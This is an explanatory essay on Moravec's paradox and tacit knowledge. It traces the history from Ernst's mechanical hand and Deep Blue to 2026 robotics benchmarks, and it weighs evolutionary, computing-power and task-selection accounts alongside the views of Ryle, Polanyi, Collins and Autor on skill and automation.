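# Moravec's paradox and embodied skill as a limit on AI power

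## What machines found easy and what they found hard

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines do well at reasoning tasks people find hard and badly at perception and movement people find easy. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described it in the 1980s. Chess is the usual illustration. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, give the score as 3.5 to 2.5 and the machine's speed as roughly 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could not see or touch the board. Its processors stood in a locked room down the hall, and members of the IBM team took turns sitting opposite Kasparov. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), they typed his moves into a terminal and moved the pieces for the computer.

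Machines also succeeded at Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google laboratory DeepMind, won four games out of five against Lee Sedol. Google called Lee the best player of the last decade in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The British Go Association's match report, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), records that Aja Huang of DeepMind sat across from Lee and relayed moves between the program and the physical board.

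Neither company had much reason to build an arm for the occasion, so the person in the chair is more an illustration of the paradox than a test of it. Moravec's own account is stronger evidence. By the start of the 1990s his university had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess among the top hundred players in the world, but Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that robotics could offer only "a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving normal chess pieces". In December 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence wrote in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* that language models could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not write the answer down with a pencil.

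The effort to give computers hands is nearly as old as the effort to make them play chess, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, contributed to both. In 1950 he published the ideas on which most later chess programs were based. About a decade later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he supervised Heinrich Ernst's doctoral thesis, *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (Ernst, 1961). Ernst connected an arm and hand to the TX-0, an early transistorized computer, and had it pick up blocks and stack them. He explained in a summary of the work that a human interpreter usually stands between the computer and the physical world. MH-1 was meant to take over part of that person's job by perceiving the scene and working out how to achieve a goal that somebody had given it. Thirty-five years later, a person still sat at the chessboard to move the computer's pieces.

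### The roboticists and the philosopher

Ernst's program and Deep Blue's ancestors were developed alongside symbolic AI, the family of programs that reason by applying explicit rules to explicit facts. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, gave an example of such a rule from the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon: "if you're on the wrong side of a door, go through it". The program compared its current situation with the one it was meant to reach, identified the kind of difference between them, and applied whatever method its programmers had listed for that kind. The programmers did not need to know the solution in advance, only which sorts of step were worth trying. But the rule doesn't specify how to go through the door, including where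 the handle is, how hard to push, and how to stop the door swinging back. More than forty years later, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" in which getting through a self-closing door was the top task in one category, and Physical Intelligence counted it as an achievement when its robot did it.

People who had built robots noticed the gap first. Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and arms to their computers and were shocked by the results. Programs that did pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. In the late 1960s, Minsky and Seymour Papert built a block-stacking robot with touch sensors in its fingertips, a camera and hundreds of small programs. Even keeping it from reusing blocks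 already in its tower took careful thought. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky concluded that many everyday problems were more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard. Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, put the point most strongly, writing in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that problem solving, language and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move about and react to its surroundings. He and Moravec both attributed the difference to evolution, which has shaped seeing and moving for far longer than it has shaped reasoning.

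The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject earlier. In December 1965 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, published his attack on artificial intelligence research, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). It began with predictions that Simon had made in 1957, including that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus compared these predictions with the field's results. In October 1960 the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, which he judged the field's clearest failure. He thought the problem lay in the method rather than the field's youth, because people cope with situations without first breaking them down into explicit facts and rules, and a program made of facts and rules could not do the same.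 He gave the body more prominence in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, which has a whole chapter on its role in intelligent behaviour.

On symbolic AI Moravec and Dreyfus were close to agreement. Newell, Simon and their followers had made a "giant mistake", Moravec wrote in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Hanson and Moravec (1998), when they hoped to reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. What separated him from Dreyfus was the remedy. Moravec thought the field was short of computing power, and he tried to say by how much. The calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by Moravec, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. A human retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each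 detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers had computers that ran at around one million. By this estimate, the early robots had a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed, so nobody should have expected much of them.

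It followed that robots would catch up when computers did. In 1991 Moravec expected the necessary hardware in less than fifty years, and he hoped that between 2000 and 2010 robots would be able to handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients. Those robots did not arrive by 2010. His dates for human-level machines had already changed more than once, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he had thought such machines might take ten years to develop with a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. By 2004 he expected a personal computer to have the necessary power by about 2030.

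Dreyfus would have expected nothing from a faster machine running the same kind of program. He wrote that real progress on the hard parts of intelligence must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. People often remember this as the broader claim that machines will never do it, but it allows for a machine that learns in something like the way a brain does. Moravec expected robots to learn, but in 1991 he listed neural networks among the well-publicised fads that had produced showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. Neither man had identified neural networks as the method that would later change both language and robotics.

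### Where the claims held and where they failed

The old claims failed most plainly on language. Brooks had argued in 1990 that typed input and output were of no further interest, because nothing tied them to the physical world. By 2025 he was writing that large language models had succeeded as "self-contained language machines", without the grounding in experience that everyone, himself included, had thought necessary. The same essay holds that manipulation has been hard for every roboticist since Ernst and remains so. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to replace people at manual work within decades. So the old claims held up for handling objects but not for language and reasoning. An account of them has to explain why systems without bodies came to write and reason so well, if intelligence needs a body, and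 why robot hands did not improve along with everything else, if only computing power was missing.

Deep Blue won the chess match even though it needed a person to move its pieces. This gives some reason to doubt the inference, drawn by some sceptics of AI risk, that a machine without skilled hands can do little in the world, whatever it can work out. But IBM's staff were willing to help, the task was trivial and everyone had agreed the rules. Whether a lack of physical skill limits what an AI can bring about depends on how far those conditions hold in other settings, and on how long AI lacks that skill.

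### Terms

Sensorimotor skill is the ability to guide movement by what one sees, feels and hears while moving. Manipulation means handling objects by grasping, inserting, folding, pouring or using tools. Dexterity is manipulation that needs fine control of fingers and force, such as turning a key in a stiff lock.

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them. Developers train it by showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting the connections to bring its output closer to the right one, rather than by writing rules for it. According to Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, the symbolic AI school took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, while the neural network school took learning as its model and relied on statistics. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to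 predict text, and now often images and actions as well, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Engineers once wrote policies by hand, using simplified equations for the physics of the machine. For walking, they now mostly have a neural network practise in simulation until it learns which movement suits each reading, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy made by training a model that has already learned from images and text on recorded robot movements. It takes a camera picture and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movement commands.

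The recorded movements come largely from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. In one common setup, the operator moves one robot by hand and an identical robot copies the motion. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, describes people using this method to record a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, then training a network to imitate the recordings. The operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches, so the recordings contain little information about force.

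Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Companies often report more lenient measures as well. On its household challenges, Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52% and an average "task progress" of 72%, which gives credit for the part of a task the robot completed. A robot that makes most of a sandwich and then drops it on the floor would score well on task progress, but the attempt would count as a failure in the success rate.

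Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot can have a high success rate on one door in one laboratory and still transfer very poorly. Agility Robotics makes a humanoid robot that could probably handle one particular staircase. But when Quanta Magazine asked the company's Jonathan Hurst in early 2026 whether it could handle any set of stairs or any doorway, he said, "Not reliably."

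### Chronology

- **1961.** Ernst finishes his thesis at MIT on a computer-controlled hand that stacks blocks.
- **1965.** Dreyfus publishes *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.
- **Late 1960s.** Minsky and Papert build their block-stacking robot at MIT.
- **1972.** Dreyfus extends his case in *What Computers Can't Do*.
- **1986–1990.** Minsky, Moravec and Brooks publish their versions of the paradox. Moravec's best-known statement of it appears in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.
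- **May 1997.** Deep Blue beats Kasparov, thirty years later than Simon had predicted.
- **2015.** Humanoid robots compete in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Falls are common.
- **March 2016.** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
- **2023.** Google DeepMind introduces vision-language-action models.
- **December 2025.** Physical Intelligence trains robots on Holson's challenges, with under nine hours of new data for most tasks.
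- **November 2026.** Google DeepMind announces a trial of a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a test of general-purpose language models steering a simulated one.

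## Moravec's paradox and the tests of it

People use the name Moravec's paradox for three different claims, and each needs different evidence. Moravec's own claim was about the programs of his day. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that it was comparatively easy to bring a computer to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". A 1980s robot that saw and moved as well as a one-year-old would refute this, and so would evidence that the reasoning programs were much worse than he said. No such robot is known. The reasoning programs were weaker than his sentence suggests, as Moravec more or less conceded in 1991, when he limited the comparison to "very narrow areas of rational thought" such as chess and theorem proving. He noted that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe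 an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. With that limit, his claim about the programs of his day is correct, and the abilities of later machines don't affect it.

Most people now understand Moravec's paradox as a general law that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) put it in nearly those words in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, with locomotion and chess as their examples. Two examples cannot establish a general law. To do that, someone would have to take a fair sample of tasks, score how hard each one is for people and for machines, and find that one score tends to fall as the other rises. If the scores rose together or were unrelated, the law would be false.

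The remaining claim is a forecast that machines will take over physical skill last. Erdil (2024) made a testable version of this forecast in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI. He expected AI to automate much of mathematical and scientific research, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He would be wrong if robots were fixing pipes while companies still needed people to write their software.

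Moravec was not consistent about the order in which machines would match human abilities. In 1998 he compared those abilities to a landscape and computing power to water rising over it. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess was in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the last peaks, which would be submerged within half a century. But his 1991 timetable for robots put moving and handling things in 2000–2010, before reasoning in 2030–2040. He thought reasoning programs needed small amounts of tidy information, which a robot could supply only after learning to simulate its surroundings.

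### The evolutionary explanation

In *Mind Children*, Moravec explains the paradox by the age of the skills involved. Natural selection has been improving how animals see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain is therefore very efficient at the old skills and clumsy at the new one, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Everybody has the old skills and uses them without effort, so people don't notice how difficult they are. Reasoning feels hard because people are bad at it. It is therefore much easier to build a machine that equals a person at chess than one that equals a person at crossing a cluttered room.

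Arithmetic is the clearest case. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec estimated that people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes what a few hundred, rewired for calculation, could do in milliseconds.

A skill's age doesn't fully explain how hard it is for computers. Erdil points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. Erdil also suggests that this result surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the average one. Heavy selection leaves little variation,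 so a task like picking up a cup seems easy because nearly everyone can do it.

His other correction concerns what people inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain about 100 trillion connections, or more than 30,000 connections per letter, so genes cannot set the connections one by one. They can only set the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts. In *Mind Children* Moravec had written of a billion years of experience "encoded" in the sensory and motor parts of the brain. By 1998 he too had noticed the mismatch with the genome, and he described the human brain as largely made of regular structures that learning trims into shape. The mismatch weakens the pessimistic reading of the paradox. If evolution mostly supplied a good way of learning, engineers need a good learning method, or enough data to make up for a worse one, and don't have to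 reproduce a billion years of experience.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more dismissive of the evolutionary explanation, which he calls highly dubious in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that was online by February 2026. Moravec had praised programs like STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Narayanan replies that such programs only worked in closed domains with complete rules. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for machines. He speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath. He is right about STRIPS, and Moravec's broken bicycle illustrates the same point. His speculation now looks less convincing, since language models learned to reason without first learning to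 move.

A more basic weakness is that the explanation concerns brains. It accounts well for why people misjudge which tasks are complicated, but using it to make predictions about machines requires assuming that engineers will struggle with a skill roughly in proportion to how much evolution it took to produce. The supply of training data has nothing to do with evolution, and it can make a skill easier or harder to engineer than its evolutionary history suggests.

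### The computing estimate

In 1998 Moravec tried to put a number on the gap by estimating the whole brain at 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). His figure for the retina follows from his assumptions, but the factor of 100,000 by which he scaled it up to the brain doesn't clearly follow. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At a full square centimetre, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres would be only 30,000 times as large. A smaller retina would give a larger ratio, but he doesn't state the size that yields 100,000. A year later he used weight instead, dividing a 1,500-gram brain by the 0.02 grams of retinal tissue that processes images. That gives a factor of 75,000, and he rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS. His earlier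 estimate, which he repeated in 1991, used the same figure for the retina but put the brain at ten trillion operations per second, a tenth as much. A tenfold uncertainty shifts the date when computers would reach the brain's power by only three or four doublings of computer power.

Moravec also checked his figure for the brain's computing power against chess. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was worth roughly 3 million MIPS at chess, or one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support. The support is weak because nobody had independently measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

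From this he expected cheap computers to reach brain scale in the 2020s. He expected robots to take longer, and in 1999 he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities. If he was wrong that robots lacked computing power, he wrote, some skills would "elude implementation in robots even after they have enough computer power".

By one estimate that condition now holds. Erdil puts the brain at between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion arithmetic operations per second, and considers a single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, to be comparable. Yet in December 2025 Physical Intelligence's robots still failed about half of their attempts at household tasks. Moravec's more modest predictions had already proved wrong. He thought 5,000 MIPS would be enough for a robot that could be programmed for almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010.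 High-end desktop computers ran at 1,000 MIPS when he wrote, and he reported that speeds were doubling every year, which would take them past 5,000 within three years. Computers became fast enough, but the robots he predicted did not follow, so computing power was at most one of the things missing. He had supposed that such a failure would expose some fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack. A shortage of recorded movements to learn from could also explain it, without any new principle.

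### Whether the tasks were a fair sample

Narayanan objects mainly to the general law. He says that nobody has ever tested it and that it seems true only because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Countless tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve thousands of these every day without attracting attention. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, made much the same objection but attributed the apparent pattern to memory, arguing that people remember the surprising cases and forget the ones that went as expected.

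A toy example makes the mechanism visible. The scores below are invented, and run from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

| Task | For people | For machines |
|---|---|---|
| Telling how bright an image is | 1 | 1 |
| Adding single digits | 2 | 1 |
| Playing tic-tac-toe | 2 | 2 |
| Predicting stock prices | 9 | 9 |
| Picking hit songs | 9 | 8 |
| Reading an undeciphered script | 10 | 9 |
| Playing soccer | 3 | 9 |
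| Folding a shirt | 2 | 8 |
| Spreading peanut butter | 1 | 8 |
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers without paper | 9 | 1 |
| Beating a chess grandmaster | 10 | 3 |
| Finding one phrase in a million pages | 8 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns measures how far they move together. It runs from −1, when one score falls in step as the other rises, to +1, when they rise in step. To calculate it, take each score's distance from its column's average (5.5 for people, 5 for machines) and multiply the two distances for each task. Add up these products, then divide by the square root of the two columns' summed squared distances multiplied together. For all twelve tasks:

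18 / √(167 × 152) = +0.11

That is close to no relation at all. Now drop the first six tasks, as uninteresting. The averages happen to stay the same, and the remaining six give:

−67 / √(77.5 × 70) = −0.91

Nothing about people or machines has changed, and a near-perfect inverse law has appeared.

The example proves that selection could produce the pattern, but not that it did. It has three tasks of each kind because that gives a neat result, and a different mix would give a different answer. No agreed list of all tasks exists, so the "true" correlation depends on which tasks are counted.

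The nearest thing to a neutral list is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used three AI models to score more than 19,000 O\*NET task descriptions on factors taken from Erdil's version of the paradox, including how much human performance varies and how much training data exists. Management, science and engineering were rated most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction least. Using O\*NET deals with the sampling problem, but the study doesn't test the paradox, because the models judged each description against the theory and nobody measured whether a machine could do the work. One of the models also rated almost any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which helped to put pharmacy technicians among the five most exposed occupations.

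### What measurements of difficulty show

In the most direct test so far, Wang, Insulla and Montanari gave 100 puzzles of five kinds to people and to three AI models (*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, September 2026). They measured difficulty for people by how long they took to answer correctly, and for the models by how much reasoning text they produced before a valid answer. Within each kind of puzzle, the two measures rose together, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

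Two kinds of puzzle account for most of the reversal. Arithmetic puzzles, in which the solver had to make 24 from four given numbers, were the hardest for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. Comparing mazes with arithmetic therefore shows Moravec's paradox, but comparing one maze with another shows the opposite. A commenter on the forum post had proposed a similar explanation, in which difficulty has many separate scales, and people and machines may closely agree on the order of tasks along each scale but reach very different points on it.

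Like the toy example, the pooled figure does not establish a general law, because a different set of five puzzles could have reversed its sign. The study also left out anything hard for either people or models, because it used only puzzles that both could solve reliably.

Within other kinds of work, too, tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for AI. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that when choosing which of two offensive posts to moderate, six AI models reasoned most about the pairs that took people longest, with correlations from 0.85 to 0.93. In software, the best-known measure from the research organisation METR is built on the same relation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff time skilled people on each task and fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the human time. The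 measure depends on agents doing worse on tasks that take experts longer, whereas the general law, if it held inside programming, would mean they did best on those tasks.

Comparisons across more varied tasks also go against the law, but the results are more mixed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks on an ordinary computer. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, although the law predicts that they should be easy. The tasks that would take a person under half an hour showed something like the pattern Moravec observed. Only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, largely because of what the agents had to see and click on. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that handle images and text. Across its six tasks, those that were harder for children tended to be harder for the models, although the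 models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mental rotation (picturing how an object looks when turned). *CogToM* (2026) tests how well language models follow other people's thoughts and perceptions. The models were mostly more accurate on questions where human experts agreed more. The exception was a group of perception questions on which the experts always agreed and the models averaged below 30%.

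So the general law is false as people usually state it. The results better fit the weaker claim that, among tasks of the same kind, those harder for people are usually harder for machines, but that ease for people is a poor guide to whether a machine can do a task at all.

### Vision, driving and the order of automation

The selection objection weakens the forecast less, because the forecast only needs to compare physical skill with other kinds of work. Computer vision is a bigger problem for the forecast. Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, and it meets both of Erdil's conditions because it is ancient and vital to survival. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips brought a sudden jump in object recognition. Narayanan notes that the main ideas behind them dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. Machines learned to recognise objects well before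 they could hold a conversation, even though sight is far older than language, so the age of a skill did not determine which came first.

The 2012 advance was in naming the object in a photograph, which is a small part of what people do with their eyes. The results on mental rotation and computer use show that models in 2026 still had trouble with other parts. But a forecaster in 2010 who used Moravec's argument to predict that machines would not recognize objects well for decades would have been wrong within about two years.

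Driving, which depends on sight and movement, is a slower counterexample. In October 1995 Navlab V, an experimental car from Moravec's university, steered itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States, with a 25-MIPS laptop at the centre of its driving system. Cars that need no driver took decades more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that Tesla's self-driving improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, while the length of software and reasoning tasks that AI could manage doubled every two to six months. Even so, driverless cars reached public roads while people still did most legal work, and Narayanan considers the cars much safer than human drivers.

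Narayanan's own view of what remains hard has become outdated faster. He wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". By September 2026, Wang and colleagues could cite AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and they judged the latest systems comparable to highly skilled human researchers. Narayanan's claim no longer holds for mathematics, but it is less clear whether it holds for law. He had suggested that the real limit on AI reasoning might be a lack of quick and reliable ways to check answers, and mathematics has these while legal argument does not.

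Erdil's forecast has done well so far. In the two years after he made it, AI advanced much further in mathematics and software than in physical work like plumbing. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its software tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours of expert work. This supports the order he predicted, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do a plumber's job. Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics must improve slowly because it is a hard problem. Object recognition was also a hard problem, and progress was slow for decades until the necessary method, chips and data were all available.

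## Tacit knowledge, or skill that cannot be put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Anyone can tell a cup from a bowl, for example, but no one can list the steps. Object recognition waited decades for a method partly because programmers could not write down how people do it. This was a problem for symbolic AI, which needed rules. The sociologist Harry Collins (2024) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that programmers in the 1980s and 1990s interviewed experts and tried to turn their answers into code. Experts can pass on only the rules they can state. Whether this limits machines in general, or only machines that need rules, depends on what "cannot put into words" means.

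### Knowing how and knowing that

In a lecture in London in 1945, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as cook an omelette or make a good joke. In the published version, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too. At some point he has to be able to apply a maxim without further instruction.

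Ryle did not think that know-how was especially bodily, and his examples include arguing and persuading juries. He held that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he denied that the skill consists in knowing the explanation. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules, and Ryle rejected the suggestion that they must have known those rules "implicitly", because a fool could also know them implicitly and still reason badly.

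Some philosophers think Ryle was wrong to separate know-how from factual knowledge. Stanley and Williamson argue in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On this view, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. They reply to Ryle's regress argument by saying that people use facts without first considering them, as when somebody leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically.

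The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an obvious counterexample to the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows the fact but still doesn't know how to swim. Defenders of the factual view often answer that the beginner doesn't know it in a practical way, and critics complain that "in a practical way" just means knowing how. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the answer fails. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, defends the older view that know-how is an ability, and one that depends on the body. Stanley and Williamson had argued that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, although she no longer can. Noë compares her at first to a pianist without a piano, who has the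 ability but not the means to use it. He thinks it becomes less plausible that she still knows how as the years pass and her brain reorganises.

Philosophers disagree about whether skill is a kind of factual knowledge, but the answer matters little for machines. Both sides accept that a beginner who is told how to swim still cannot swim, and anyone who writes rules for a robot faces the same difficulty. Carlotta Pavese, a philosopher who defends the factual view, explains this by proposing that practical knowledge resembles a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. Deep Blue could play chess from explicit instructions because every instruction ended in an operation that its circuits could perform. A robot told to make a sandwich has no such operations. The robotics company Physical Intelligence points out that telling a robot to pick up the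 knife first is no use if it has never learned to pick up a knife.

### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is a familiar face, which people can pick out from a million others without being able to say how. In an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observes that someone may have no idea how they stay upright on a bicycle, or a completely wrong idea, and still cycle happily.

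Polanyi explained this by a difference in attention. A skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts, such as small muscular movements, without attending to them. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Polanyi also cited experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked to identify them.

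Polanyi's claim is about the person who has the skill. He granted that an observer might discover which movements a cyclist makes, and replied that the cyclist knew how to make them before anyone had found out. He even supplied a formula for balancing. A rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve on that side. Riding round a curve of radius r at speed v pushes the rider outwards with an acceleration of v²/r, while gravity (g) pulls a bicycle leaning at a small angle α further over with an acceleration of about gα. The two cancel when

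r = v² / (gα).

At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees (0.087 radians), the curve must have a radius of 25 / (9.8 × 0.087), or about 29 metres. Doubling the lean halves the radius, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

No cyclist does this calculation, and it would be of little use to a beginner, who would fall before finishing it. The formula also leaves out how to move the handlebars and the body to get into the curve. If Ryle was right, it would be a mistake to say that ordinary cyclists know the formula implicitly, because it describes the path they take, and they could be producing that path in a quite different way.

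### Collins's three kinds

Collins thinks that Polanyi ran together several reasons why people fail to put knowledge into words, and he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins's example comes from the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which American laboratories already had working. Everyone who succeeded had talked to people who knew how, rather than relying on written sources alone. One wire had to be short. In the early days the builders did not necessarily know that, but they copied designs in which it happened to be short. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that if nobody knew about the wire, there was no knowledge of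 it to call tacit. The objection is fair, but copying still passed on a crucial detail that neither the teacher nor the learner had noticed. A machine that learns from examples can pick up details in the same way.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle or typing without looking at the keys. Collins attributes the difficulty to the limits of human bodies and brains. He suggests that a robot with much faster reactions might ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula for balancing.

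Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. In a magazine essay excerpted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says that balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge but riding it in traffic takes collective knowledge. Language is collective too, since no individual decides what counts as correct English. Most activities mix kinds of tacit knowledge. A machine could do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be depends on what other people will accept.

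Collins originally expected machines to have the most trouble with collective tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviews of his 2010 book on the subject, he wrote that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He added that this was not a prophecy.

Machines then made more progress with language than with bodily skill. By 2024 Collins had refocused his criticism, because neural networks were now learning in a way much closer to how people learn from their society. His own research on expertise had also suggested that "language contains practice", meaning that somebody immersed for long enough in a group's talk can pass as a member without doing its work. His earlier ranking ordered kinds of knowledge by how hard they are to state. It was a poor guide to what a neural network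 that learns from examples would learn first, because such a network doesn't need anyone to state the knowledge.

His remaining objection is that people never write down some of what they know. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) revisits a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The paper was by a physics professor, and one respondent called it professionally done, but the physicists ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised the paper's style and hostility to relativity as typical of cranks. They had learned to make such judgements largely through conversation within a closed group of experts, which language models have no access to.

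Collins and Thorne also argue that models often improve because people have since written about the questions the models used to get wrong. They cite a trick puzzle that ChatGPT failed in 2023 and models could solve about a year later. That may be true of the puzzle, but it cannot explain how AI has solved open mathematical problems, because nobody had written down the answers. The point about conversation is stronger, but the obstacle it identifies is a missing record, and recording the physicists' conversations would remove part of that obstacle without making any rules explicit.

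### Which jobs computers took over

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the MIT economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers displaced workers in middle-wage jobs while employment grew in high-wage and low-wage ones. He argued that programmers can automate a task only when they can specify its steps. They could do this for bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, which were mostly middle-wage jobs, but not for the judgement and persuasion in well-paid professional work or the flexible physical work of cleaners, cooks and carers, who are mostly paid little.

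Autor divides work differently from Moravec's paradox. He groups persuading a jury with cleaning a hotel room because nobody can write out full instructions for either. His division fits the evidence from the decades of hand-written programs better than Moravec's does, since the reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only on narrow problems with complete rules.

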